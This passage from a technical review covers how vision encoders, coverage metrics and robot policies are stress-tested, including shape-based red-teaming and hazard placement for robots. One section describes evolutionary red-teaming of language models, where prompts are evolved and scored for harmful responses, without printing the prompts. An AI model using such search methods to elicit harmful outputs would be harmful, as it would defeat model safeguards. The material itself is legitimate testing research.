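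Whether CLIP's collisions caused the early failures on MMVP is less clear. *Eyes Wide Shut?* sorts the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting, and finds that LLaVA-1.5 does worse on the patterns that are harder for CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. But nine patterns are few data points, and some may be harder for any model. Adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 28.0%, only five more pairs, and an older LLaVA's from 5.5% to 16.7%. Missing detail in CLIP explains some of the failures, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that models also failed to use detail that CLIP had captured.

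*Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used the same search with slightly different thresholds, at least 0.9 for CLIP and at most 0.55 for DINOv2. People then wrote 800 test cases from the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. People have to check the pairs because DINOv2, the reference, can also be wrong. It might separate two photographs because of a background irrelevant to the task. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues similarly object that pairs defined by a disagreement between two encoders can't be used to tell whether either encoder alone separates the right answers.

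### Why one encoder's failures spread

MultiMon never ran an image generator during its search, yet most of the sentence pairs it found made image generators fail. Many of these generators take their captions as embeddings from CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP encodes "a few cups" and "many cups" almost identically, the generator gets nearly the same input for both, and at least one picture will probably be wrong. The same sentences can therefore cause errors in every system that uses the encoder, including ones released after the search. Tong and colleagues say that repairing CLIP wouldn't be enough, because most of the systems built on it would need retraining to work with the new embeddings.

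Several robot policies built on one vision encoder could share failures for the same reason. A collision in the encoder matters less if a policy has other sensors, or if training the policy also changed the encoder.

Sharing an encoder is only part of the explanation. Tong and colleagues also tried 27 inputs from the paper's figures on two systems that don't rely on CLIP in the same way: DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. About 70% of the inputs failed on each. The inputs were hand-picked, so they were probably harder than most, but the high failure rate suggests that different encoders share some blind spots.

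### Blind spots that both networks share

The search never returns a pair of inputs that the target and the reference both embed close together. A CLIP search with DINOv2 as its reference would find the two cups only if DINOv2's embeddings reflected the seam. Such a search therefore misses more failures when the two networks share more blind spots.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) suggests that different encoders can share many blind spots. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views of a room, one of which contradicts the others, for instance because two objects have swapped places. The paper tested 17 encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2 models, by choosing the view whose embedding was least similar to the other three. This identified the right view 17–22% of the time, and only 5–10% of the time for swapped objects, while guessing would give 25%. The score for swapped objects is probably so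 far below chance because a new camera angle moved the embedding more than the swap did. The test compared only whole-image embeddings, and the patch embeddings might still separate the views.

Other blind spots are specific to one family of encoders. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed the object, colour or number in image captions and tested whether encoders ranked the original caption above the altered one. One CLIP model did so 66–95% of the time, depending on the type of change, while a SigLIP model did so 47–49% of the time, which is about chance. SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, does better than CLIP on a different task. *Readout Blindness* (2026) used both to locate objects in the same photographs, and the estimated positions contradicted the correct spatial relation 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with SigLIP 2.

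Image generators also share some blind spots but not others. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared which concepts four generators produce too rarely or too often, and found some problems in all four and others in only one. Two versions of Stable Diffusion with similar designs and training had very similar problems, with a correlation of 0.82. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that larger CLIP-type models improved on only two of its nine patterns. A tester should therefore probably choose a reference trained differently from the target, not just a larger model of the same kind.

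Using many references may help less than hoped. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues studied medical images that most of their encoders had placed badly. For most of these images, a classifier trained on at least one encoder's embeddings still gave the right answer. But with many classifiers, some will be right by luck. The combined classifiers missed about as many of these images as a single classifier, unless they also flagged most images without the disease.

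The reference can also be human judgment or a simulator's settings. For *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), people looked through image pairs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99 and picked out the pairs whose images were clearly different. A simulator's settings record differences that no camera would show, such as a cup's weight. A tester could look for two scenes where the policy's embeddings are almost the same but the cup's weight is very different, and run the policy in both. This would catch the dropped ceramic cup even if no vision network could distinguish it from the paper one, as long as someone had thought to make weight one of the settings.

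## What coverage measures count

A team has to decide when it has run enough tests. A coverage figure helps by measuring how much the tests have reached, which in ordinary software usually means how much of the code. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's statements that ran at least once during testing.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input is one particular number. Random tests will almost never include that number, but a coverage report would list the faulty statement as never run, so the tester would know where to look. Full coverage, however, doesn't prove that a program is free of bugs, because a statement that divides by x can run in a hundred tests without x ever being zero.

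### From statements to neurons

Statement coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost the same code runs for every input. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting neurons instead, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as the neural-network variant of statement coverage:

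neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t, and the outputs of each layer are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

DeepXplore, a test generator by Pei and colleagues, alters an image to activate neurons that earlier tests did not and to make several similar networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. One driving network steered left in a photograph of a bend but right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. Pei and colleagues pursued both goals because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault.

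A toy network shows what the figure counts. Suppose it takes two numbers, a light level l and a table height h, which both run from −1 to 1 with 0 as the usual setting. It has four neurons:

- bright = max(0, l)
- dim = max(0, −l)
- high = max(0, h)
- low = max(0, −h)

The first test has bright light and a high table (l = 1, h = 1), so the neurons output (1, 0, 1, 0). With t = 0.5, coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The second test has dim light and a low table, which gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Each neuron has now exceeded the threshold once, so coverage is 100%. If the network fails only in dim light with a high table, these two tests miss the failure, and no further test can raise coverage.

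The problem gets worse as networks grow, because n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, while neuron coverage requires only that each neuron be on at least once.

### Surprise as distance from the training data

Later measures look at the whole embedding instead of single neurons. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) proposes measuring how differently a network behaves on a test input and on its training data. A good test, on this view, is surprising but not too surprising. In *FuzzInsight* (2026), Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner give the distance-based version as

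surprise(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(a)‖ / ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖

where φ is the network's embedding. Among the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as x, a is the nearest to x. Among those it puts in other classes, b is the nearest to a. Surprise is therefore high when x is far from its own class compared with the gap between classes. RoboART's anomaly score is a close relative, without the division.

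To turn surprise into coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit U into equal buckets and calculates the share that contain at least one test.

Suppose the toy network learned from two scenes in ordinary light. One had a high table, with embedding (0, 0, 1, 0) and the answer "reach up", and the other had a low table, with embedding (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer "reach down". The two embeddings are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The first test, (1, 0, 1, 0), is at distance 1 from the high-table scene, so its surprise is 1/1.41 = 0.71. The second test also scores 0.71. If the range from 0 to 2 is split into ten buckets, both scores fall in the one from 0.6 to 0.8, so the two tests cover 10% of the surprise range, although they covered 100% of the neurons.

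The lower figure is a correct sign that there is more to test, but it doesn't help find the failure. The scene with dim light and a high table, (0, 1, 1, 0), also has a surprise of 0.71, so adding it wouldn't raise either figure. Surprise measures how far a scene is from the training data and ignores the direction.

### What went with higher neuron coverage

Test generators soon began using neuron coverage as a goal, on the assumption that raising it makes tests better. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this assumption on eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They took two standard attacks, which make small changes to images to cause errors, and added a term that pushed the activations in a layer to be more even, which switches on more neurons. They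 varied the weight on this term to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage.

They then correlated coverage with the share of images each network got wrong. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 comparisons. Only two of the correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or above), and 33 were negative.

Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. One measure of naturalness uses features from a separate image network to compute the distance between the altered images and the originals, with a larger distance meaning less natural images. This distance rose with coverage in 24 of 32 comparisons, though many of the correlations weren't statistically significant. In one pair of test sets, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96.

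Raising neuron coverage can make the tests less varied. When Harel-Canada and colleagues altered a balanced set of digit images to raise coverage by about 40%, the digit-recognition network classed 45% of the altered images as 8s. Pictures of an 8 activate more neurons in that network than pictures of a 6 do.

The result on errors is weaker than it looks, because the attack was optimised for two goals at once. As the weight on making activations even rose from zero to its maximum, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%, but one would expect almost any second goal to lower it. The result shows that pursuing coverage this way produces fewer failures, but not that a test set which happens to have high coverage is worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined tests made by DeepXplore and another generator, DeepTest, and found no strong positive link between coverage and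 errors. Many of those images had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. They claim only that neuron coverage is a poor goal to maximise, not that it is useless.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the errors credited to coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples that accompanied it. In a direct comparison, Yan and colleagues found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than one that followed the network's gradients towards errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) later set out to replicate that comparison.

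### Replies and later criteria

One reply is that coverage was never supposed to predict the number of errors. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that a test set of only extreme cases can cause many errors and still have low coverage, because it leaves the ordinary cases untested. This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of breadth. But teams raise coverage to find more faults, or at least different ones, so the measure still needs some connection to faults.

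Others responded by designing better criteria. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which drops the threshold and measures how much the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. Kim and colleagues object that this isn't a coverage measure. In their view, a coverage figure should never fall when someone adds a test, shouldn't depend on the order of the tests, and should have a maximum so that testers know when to stop.

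Neural Coverage fails on all three counts. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set has tested everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to ignore any test that lowers the figure, but then the order matters. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest result was up to 10.4% below the highest. (Two of them, Kim and Yoo, also helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic.)

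FuzzInsight shows the current state of coverage-guided testing. Vekariya and colleagues started from images that a network classified correctly and added fog, blur or changes in brightness. They used altered images that raised coverage as starting points for more changes, and saved every misclassified image as a failure. They compared seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing the next image to alter on four image datasets, for a total of 84 set-ups.

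Retraining on the failures raised the networks' average accuracy on failures they hadn't trained on from about 3% to 80%, with only modest differences between criteria. The criteria differed far more in running time. The fastest took about two hours per dataset on average, and the slowest, which divides each neuron's range into 1,500 sections, took more than two days.

On all four datasets, the runs guided by neuron coverage ended with the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven. The gaps are only a few points, and the criteria rank in nearly the same order on three datasets, an order that could be an artefact of how the team tallied the figures. Still, it is hard to see any benefit in these numbers from aiming at one criterion rather than another.

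The choice of starting images mattered more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, retraining gained 84 points when the search spread its changes over many starting images and 24 points when it kept returning to a few. All 84 set-ups used coverage guidance, so the study can't show whether random changes to a wide range of images would have done just as well.

### Cells, scores and distances

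Embedding searches for robot failures mostly use three other measures. The simplest is the number of filled cells in a grid laid over the embedding. Another is Q-DEG's score, the sum of the highest failure rates in the cells. The third is the mean pairwise distance between n tests, which Zhao and colleagues computed with DINOv2 to check Q-DEG's variety:

mean distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ distance(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs

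The first two meet Kim and colleagues' requirements, because a new test can only fill a cell or raise its best score. The coverage percentage still depends heavily on cell size, so it means little unless the tester also states the grid. For example, Q-DEG's 800 scenes could fill at most 8% of its 100 × 100 grid, but every cell of a 20 × 20 one.

The summed score mixes breadth with severity, so forty cells with a failure rate of 25% score the same as twenty with 50%. It also rises by chance, because only the highest result in each cell counts. Suppose a policy fails 3% of the time in every scene, and a search runs ten scenes from one cell four times each. The chance of at least one failure in those 40 attempts is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%, so the cell will probably score above zero even though its scenes are no harder than any others.

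Mean pairwise distance can fall when a search finds a new failure. If two failures are at distance 1 and the search adds a third halfway between them, the mean drops from 1 to 0.67. The measure also favours extremes, so two failures repeated fifty times each can score as more diverse than a hundred different ones. On a line of length 1, 50 identical failures at each end have a mean distance of 0.51, while 100 different failures spaced evenly along the line have a mean distance of 0.34.

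All three measures depend on the space in which the tester applies them. Suppose a team tests whether a robot can pick up a paper cup at each combination of three light levels and three table heights, for nine tests in all. One embedding registers light and height, and another registers height and the cup's material (paper, ceramic or glass), so each has a grid of nine cells. The tests fill all nine cells in the first grid but only three in the second, because every cup was paper.

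| Nine tests | Light–height grid | Material–height grid |
|---|---|---|
| Every light level at every height, paper cups only | 9 of 9 cells (100%) | 3 of 9 cells (33%) |
| Every material at every height, one light level only | 3 of 9 cells (33%) | 9 of 9 cells (100%) |

Neither grid is wrong, but a team using only the first could run the first nine tests and report complete coverage without trying a ceramic cup.

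FuzzInsight reports a similar result for real images. On two datasets, the failures covered more neurons than the ordinary test images did, but less of the surprise range. The ranges in this table span the results for the seven guiding criteria.

| Images | Neuron coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ordinary test set | 57% | 86% |
| House numbers, failures | 76–81% | 48–61% |
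| Traffic signs, ordinary test set | 52% | 85% |
| Traffic signs, failures | 82–86% | 45–61% |

One possible reason is that the buckets stop at U, so a very surprising image falls outside all of them. On house numbers and traffic signs, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the failures were a broader set than the ordinary images. On the other two datasets, both figures were higher for the failures.

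### Counting kinds of prompt

Red teams that test language models also have to choose a space in which to compare prompts. A search can reward a prompt for being far from earlier prompts in a sentence embedding, which is a network's numerical summary of a text. It can also use a grid whose axes people have named in advance, such as risk category and writing style. The Rainbow Teaming method keeps the strongest prompts in such a grid. Named categories are easier to interpret, but the grid has no cell for a category that nobody thought of.

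Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested how much the count of different prompts depends on the measure. Their search evolves prompts and groups similar ones into species. They compared prompts in a fixed archive of 3,139 by distance in a sentence embedding and by whether a language-inference model judged that each prompt implied the other. They also formed species in two ways. One method adds a prompt to a species if it is close enough to the species' leader. The other adds it if it is close to existing members, so a species can grow as a chain.

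| How they compared prompts | Species around a leader | Species grown as chains |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding | 356 | 167 |
| Mutual implication | 463 | 10 |

So the count for the same archive ranged from 10 to 463 kinds of prompt. The two chain results also used different minimum group sizes, but with the same size the counts were still 89 and 10. Under mutual implication, one chain included 96% of the prompts that belonged to any species, because a series of small steps can connect prompts on unrelated topics. About 81% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their species, compared with 1.7% for chains built from the sentence embedding.

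Shelar and Desell then ran a full search ten times with each of the four combinations, using 2,000 prompts per run. An automatic moderation system scored the model's responses. The 50 strongest prompts had a median score of 0.80 both in the search that typically ended with two species and in the one that typically ended with 55. In the search with the most species, 89, the median was 0.69. These differences are uncertain with only ten runs per combination. The mean pairwise distance among the strongest prompts, measured with a different embedding, fell during every search, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed the fall.

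Among the highest-scoring prompts, the search that combined the sentence embedding with chains had 21 species covering 20 topics. The search that combined mutual implication with chains had 70 prompts outside any species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt, yet they would be 70 different finds in a simple count.

### Whether more diversity meant more distinct failures

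Few of these studies counted distinct failures, so they can't settle whether higher measured diversity goes with more distinct failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted misclassified images, and a hundred of those could come from one weakness. Shelar and Desell's topics are closer to what a red team wants to know, and the number of species was a poor guide to them. But they labelled topics by comparison with the starting prompts, and two prompts on different topics may still exploit the same weakness.

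FuzzInsight provides the most encouraging evidence. In its narrowest searches, only 7% of the available starting images led to a failure, compared with 78% in its broadest. Retraining on failures from the narrowest searches lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images by 43 points, while retraining on failures from the broadest raised it slightly. This suggests that the variety in the broadest searches' failures was real and useful. However, FuzzInsight measured that variety by counting different photographs, which requires no embedding.

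Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, also measured the diversity of the tests instead of neuron activity. But the result depends on how diversity is measured. Kim and colleagues used one method that groups images by their features and found that 40 images were enough to represent all the diversity in a test set of 10,000, so that method probably misses differences that matter for testing.

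A better experiment would start with faults that are known to be different. Kim and colleagues recommend using mutants, which are copies of a network with deliberate mistakes, such as a badly chosen training setting. A test set detects a mutant if the mutant's results on it differ clearly from the original network's. In a small trial with 101 mutants, an ordinary test set detected 44, and a version with small adversarial changes that didn't alter the original network's answers detected 46. Running many test sets of equal size against the same mutants could show whether those with higher coverage detect more of them. For robots, researchers could plant several separate weaknesses in a policy, as Plumb and colleagues did with image classifiers, and count how many each search finds.

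### What a coverage figure can support

The most useful part of a coverage report is the list of empty cells. If the cell for dim light and a high table is empty, nobody has tested that combination, so the tester can try it. The list is useful for this even if coverage has no correlation with the number of failures. An empty cell in a grid over an embedding is harder to act on, because the tester may not know what kind of scene belongs there, or whether any real scene does.

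A full cell shows only that at least one test landed there. Two scenes in the same Q-DEG cell, for example, can still differ in ways that its two-dimensional map leaves out or that the target can't detect.

Even 100% coverage can't show that the space includes every difference that matters, because the percentage is calculated within that space. A second grid can reveal an omission, as the material–height grid did for the paper cups, but only if it captures the missing difference. Neither grid in that example would show that all the cups were empty and that the robot spills full ones.

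## Changing the object or scene directly

To find out whether a robot spills full cups, a tester can fill a cup and run the robot. Direct perturbation does this systematically, and once a test has run, any failure is visible even if the target has a blind spot. But the search covers only the physical quantities someone has listed, so if nobody listed how full the cup is, the tests may use only empty cups.

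It is easy to leave shape off such a list, or to vary only size. For example, RoboMD's variations for lifting a cube included three cube sizes but no other shapes.

### Searching for a shape that breaks the policy

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with an object that a policy handled well and searched for a similar one that it handled badly. They did this in a simulator for three tasks: grasping 22 household objects, plugging in a USB connector and opening drawers.

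The simulator stores an object's surface as a mesh of triangles. The search moves some of the triangles' corners (handle points) and holds others in place (anchor points). On the USB plug, anchor points cover the end that goes into the socket, so the search reshapes only the rest.

Moving the handles alone would leave spikes on the surface. To avoid this, the method gives each triangle a 3×3 matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn, and then finds the corner positions that minimise

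(mismatch with the matrices)² + λ · (movement of the anchors)²

where λ sets how firmly the anchors hold. It adjusts the matrices until the handles are close to their target positions. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so pulling one handle outwards makes the side of a bottle bulge.

The search itself looks for

θ* = argmin J(π, D_θ(M)), over all θ that give a plausible object

Here M is the original mesh, θ is the list of handle movements, D_θ(M) is the reshaped object, and J is how well the policy π performs with it. The simulator can't calculate which small movement would reduce J fastest, so the search works by trial and error. It starts each of ten rounds with ten shapes, randomly moves half of each shape's handles slightly, runs the policy, and refills the group with copies of the shapes on which the policy did worst.

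Each shape gets 64 grasps, 128 insertions or 4,096 attempts at a drawer, all from varied starting positions. A grasp succeeds only if the robot still holds the object after moving it 10 cm sideways and back.

### How far performance fell

Goel and colleagues report the relative drop in success rate from the original shape to the worst one found. If success falls from 96% to 25%, the drop is (96 − 25)/96, or 74%. For drawers, they measure how far the drawer opens instead of a success rate.

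| Task | Handles chosen by a person | Handles chosen by a model | Small deformations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 63.4% | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Opening drawers | 98.9% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| Insertion, state-based policy | 73.95% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Insertion, point-cloud policy | 71.7% | 77.7% | 43.4% |

The last column comes from runs with a limit on the average handle movement. If two handles move 2 mm and 6 mm and the limit is 2 mm, the method halves both movements, to 1 mm and 3 mm. These runs used the model's handles for grasping and the person's for the other tasks. The drops for drawers and point-cloud insertion are below the 50% that Goel and colleagues call catastrophic, but large for such small changes.

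Some of each drop is due to chance, because it compares the original with the worst of about 100 candidates. Suppose a policy grasps an object 25% of the time, the minimum for inclusion, and none of the new shapes changes that rate. With 64 independent grasps per shape, the lowest-scoring shape would score about 12%, which counts as a drop of about half. For an object that the policy grasps 90% of the time, chance would produce a drop of only about 11%. Rerunning the worst shapes from new starting positions would remove this effect.

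The direct search found a plug shape that cut the state-based insertion policy's success rate by about three quarters. That policy receives the positions of the robot's joints and gripper and an estimate of the target position, but nothing about the plug's shape. Before the robot moves, the policy's input is the same for the original plug and the reshaped one, so an embedding search like RoboART would have to predict the same success rate for both.

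### Who should choose the handles

A person chose the handles for some runs and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, chose them for others. GPT-4o received four views of the object with numbered points on its surface and suggested groups of points to move together. For a bowl, one group would widen or narrow the rim and another would change the depth. In response to a second prompt, GPT-4o ranked the groups, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and then by how well they would test a grasping policy.

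GPT-4o's handles produced larger drops than the person's for grasping and point-cloud insertion, and smaller drops for drawers and state-based insertion. Goel and colleagues attribute the insertion results to the information each policy uses. The person picked features that affect mechanical contact, which matter most to a policy that can't see the plug, while GPT-4o picked features that change how the plug looks. This is plausible, but both insertion differences could be due to chance. The state-based policy's success rates were about 25% and 31%, a gap of about one standard error with 128 attempts each.

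The drawer result is much clearer. GPT-4o's handles reduced the policy's performance far less than the person's did, and they distorted the object more. The typical increase in the paper's measure of surface complexity was 1.517 with GPT-4o's handles and 0.054 with the person's.

The grasping result may not show that the model is better than human judgment, because the person may have been a weak baseline. In a separate comparison on the same 22 objects, Goel and colleagues also tried choosing handles at random.

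| Handles | How they moved | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 63.3% |
| Random | By the search | 68.4% |
| All candidates | By the search | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o's | At random | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o's | By the search | 76.3% |

Random handles gave a drop of 68.4% with the search, compared with 63.4% for the person's handles. GPT-4o's handles therefore gave a drop about 8 points larger than random ones, and the search added 11 points to the drop from GPT-4o's handles. Most of the total drop came from changing the shape at all and from the luck of picking the worst result.

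GPT-4o also chose handles poorly on manufactured parts such as USB connectors, probably because its training data contained few of them, so Goel and colleagues let the user choose the handles in those cases. The original deformation method also used an image generator to make reshaped objects look more natural, but it badly distorted the connector end of the USB plug, even though anchors were supposed to hold that end still. Goel and colleagues left this step out, which also cut the time per shape from 10 minutes to 22 seconds.

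A direct search that takes suggestions from a model can also miss failures, though the gaps come from the model making the suggestions, not the one being tested. These gaps are probably worst for specialised parts, which are common in factories but rare in web images. A tester with the resources could run the search twice, once with the model's suggestions and once with an engineer's.

### The printed shapes

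Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the shapes that caused failures: two USB plugs, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver. They tested each plug 40 times on one robot arm and tried to grasp the bottle and the screwdriver 20 times each with another.

| Object | Original shape, real robot | New shape, simulation | New shape, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First USB plug | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second USB plug | 90% | 45% | 55% |
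| Mustard bottle | 80% | not given | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | not given | 35% |

All four drops are far too large to be due to chance, and the simulated rates for the plugs were within 10 percentage points of the real ones. However, four shapes are too few to estimate what share of the simulated failures would happen on a real robot, especially since the team doesn't explain how it picked them. The real plugs were also close copies of the simulated ones, because the simulator approximates each plug with simple convex pieces and the team printed that approximation.

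The team then trained the state-based policy further in simulation, on the original plug and one of the new ones. On the real robot, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first plug and from 55% to 82.5% with the second. This is evidence that the reshaped plugs were fair tests, because a robot could insert them. The retrained policy still can't see the plug's shape, so it must have learned a way to insert plugs that works with both shapes.

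Goel and colleagues say that this training preserved performance on the original plug. That is true of the policy trained on the second plug, which stayed at 96% in simulation, but the policy trained on the first plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, a drop of about two and a half standard errors.

### Generating shapes without a new search

Each search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics processor, which is acceptable for testing a few objects but slow for producing training data. *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a faster method called CrashGen. It is a diffusion model trained on the handle movements that earlier searches found. Given the surface points of a new object, it generates damaging movements in seconds.

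In Goel's simulation tests, CrashGen produced shapes that caused failures for over 80% of the objects it hadn't seen in training. Training a grasping policy on these shapes and the originals improved its success on unseen objects by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a real robot, compared with further training on the originals alone. Random deformations might have given some of this benefit, since they caused many failures in the earlier experiment.

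CrashGen is less independent than a direct search because it learned from failures that the earlier searches had found. It will probably suggest similar failures and miss the kinds that those searches missed. Simulating its suggestions can identify false alarms, but it can't reveal failures that CrashGen never suggested.

### Moving a hazard into the robot's path

Some direct searches look for harm instead of task failure. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one risky object to an ordinary scene, such as a knife near the object the robot should pick up. The search first finds where the gripper travels in normal runs and puts the risky object there. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the risky object about a centimetre towards the closest point of the gripper's path and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

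Across six VLAs, this produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 65–95.5% of cases. VLAs that were better at their ordinary tasks tended to behave unsafely more often, perhaps because a weak policy is less likely to reach the hazard.

The search stops at the first unsafe run, so a scene gets several chances to produce one. If the robot behaved unsafely in 26% of runs, ten runs would include at least one unsafe run 95% of the time, even if the object never moved. When Zhang and colleagues later reran the final scenes, π0.5 behaved unsafely on 59.3% of single attempts, compared with 57.0% for the starting scenes. For that policy, most of the danger came from initially placing the object in the gripper's path, and the search added little.

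### Variations chosen in advance

The simplest way to perturb objects or scenes directly is to test every policy on the same fixed list of changes. Without such changes, a policy can score well on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark whose tasks Q-DEG altered, by repeating the movements it learned. LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and those shifts are too small to see.

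Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tests. When the researchers moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% on one group of tasks, and π0.5 fell to 38%.

The team also made changes that should have altered what the robot did. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty space. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same movement as before.

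These last tests also change how we should interpret good results, because a policy that succeeds with a reworded instruction may have understood it or ignored it, and the success rate is the same either way. A tester therefore needs some changes that the policy should ignore and others that it should respond to.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 changes at three strengths, including blurred images, delayed commands and noisy joint readings. Success fell from 79–97% on the standard tasks to 40–63% on average under the changes. Two VLAs that both scored 95% on the standard tasks differed under the changes, scoring 57% and 50%.

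The results for single changes are more informative than these averages. With distracting text added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about twice in 600 attempts, although it kept roughly two thirds of its usual success rate under the other language changes. Five of the other VLAs kept 60–73% of their usual success rate with the mildest distracting text. An engineer could act on these results immediately. The overall average is harder to use because ten of the 22 changes affect the camera image and only two affect the scene, and a real robot won't encounter them in those proportions.

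Newer policies may do better on some lists of changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model, without extra training on the altered tasks, scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 tasks of *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which changes things such as the camera, lighting and layout. The lists differ too much to compare these results directly with those from the other two benchmarks.

A fixed list makes it easy to compare policies and repeat a test after retraining. But LIBERO-MOR makes one change at a time, so it can't reveal that a policy fails when blur and delay occur together if it handles each separately. A search like Q-DEG's, which varies 25 settings together, could find such combined failures among those settings.

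### What each kind of search costs

| Method | What the tester needs first | Attempts by the target |
|---|---|---|
| RoboART | Ordinary images, an image editor and the ordinary success rate | None under the changed conditions |
| RoboMD | Labelled rollouts of known variations | None after the labelled ones |
| Q-DEG | A simulator with adjustable scenes | 3,200 per policy |
| Geometric Red-Teaming | A simulator and a clean mesh of the object | 6,400 per grasped object, 12,800 per plug, 409,600 per drawer |
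| LIBERO-MOR | A simulator and a list of changes | 13,400 per policy |

The counts for Geometric Red-Teaming are ten shapes times ten rounds times the attempts per shape. They are much larger than Q-DEG's, but even the drawer search fits within a few hours because the drawer policy is small and the simulator runs many copies at once. Direct search on this scale is only practical in simulation. On a real arm, 6,400 grasps for one object, at a minute each, would take 107 hours without a break.

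For a team without a simulator, building one is therefore the main effort. Majumdar and colleagues say that building an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new setting can take months. RoboART avoids this work, but checking its predictions took more than 500 hardware attempts, and a team with a different policy can't assume the predictions will be as accurate. Testing only the few conditions predicted to be worst would take far fewer attempts, but it wouldn't reveal failures that RoboART had missed.

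Collecting labelled rollouts is the most demanding part of using RoboMD. Sagar and colleagues also describe a version that is close to direct perturbation, for cases where all the variations are known. It applies changes one after another, such as a black table and then dimmer light, until the target fails.

No study seems to have compared predicting failures from an embedding with searching for them directly, on the same target and with the same budget. Zhao and colleagues came closest by comparing Q-DEG with random sampling and CMA-ES at equal budgets, but all three methods ran the policy in every scene.

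A fair comparison could give each method 500 rollouts of the same policy. RoboMD would use them to collect labelled examples, while a direct search would use them to look for failures. Researchers would then take the 20 conditions each method ranks as worst and run the policy 20 times in each. The comparison could also include RoboART, using its 500 rollouts to check its most worrying predictions.

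## Whether failures found in simulation recur in the real world

Most failures found in large direct searches have happened only to simulated robots. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the same situation in the real world, and it can mislead a red team in two ways. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in the simulator, and a team that believes it may spend weeks repairing a robot that already works. A hidden failure occurs in reality but not in the simulator, so nobody investigates it.

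Developers often check a simulator by comparing average success rates. Yang, in *WorldGym*, for example, reports that success rates in a learned simulator correlate highly with real ones. This doesn't settle how common either error is. If a team runs the same scenes once in the simulator and once on the robot, then

simulated failures − real failures = false alarms − hidden failures

because the failures that occur in both places cancel out. Suppose the robot fails in 30 of 100 scenes in the simulator and in 30 of 100 in reality. The two errors are then equally common, but there could be none of each or 30 of each. A correlation across several policies is even weaker evidence, since it can be perfect when every simulated success rate is 20 points too low.

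Counting the simulator's errors requires running the same situations in simulation and in the real world and comparing the results one by one. It also requires repeating each run, because a policy that fails at random half the time would produce different results in simulation and reality in half of the scenes, even if the simulator were perfect.

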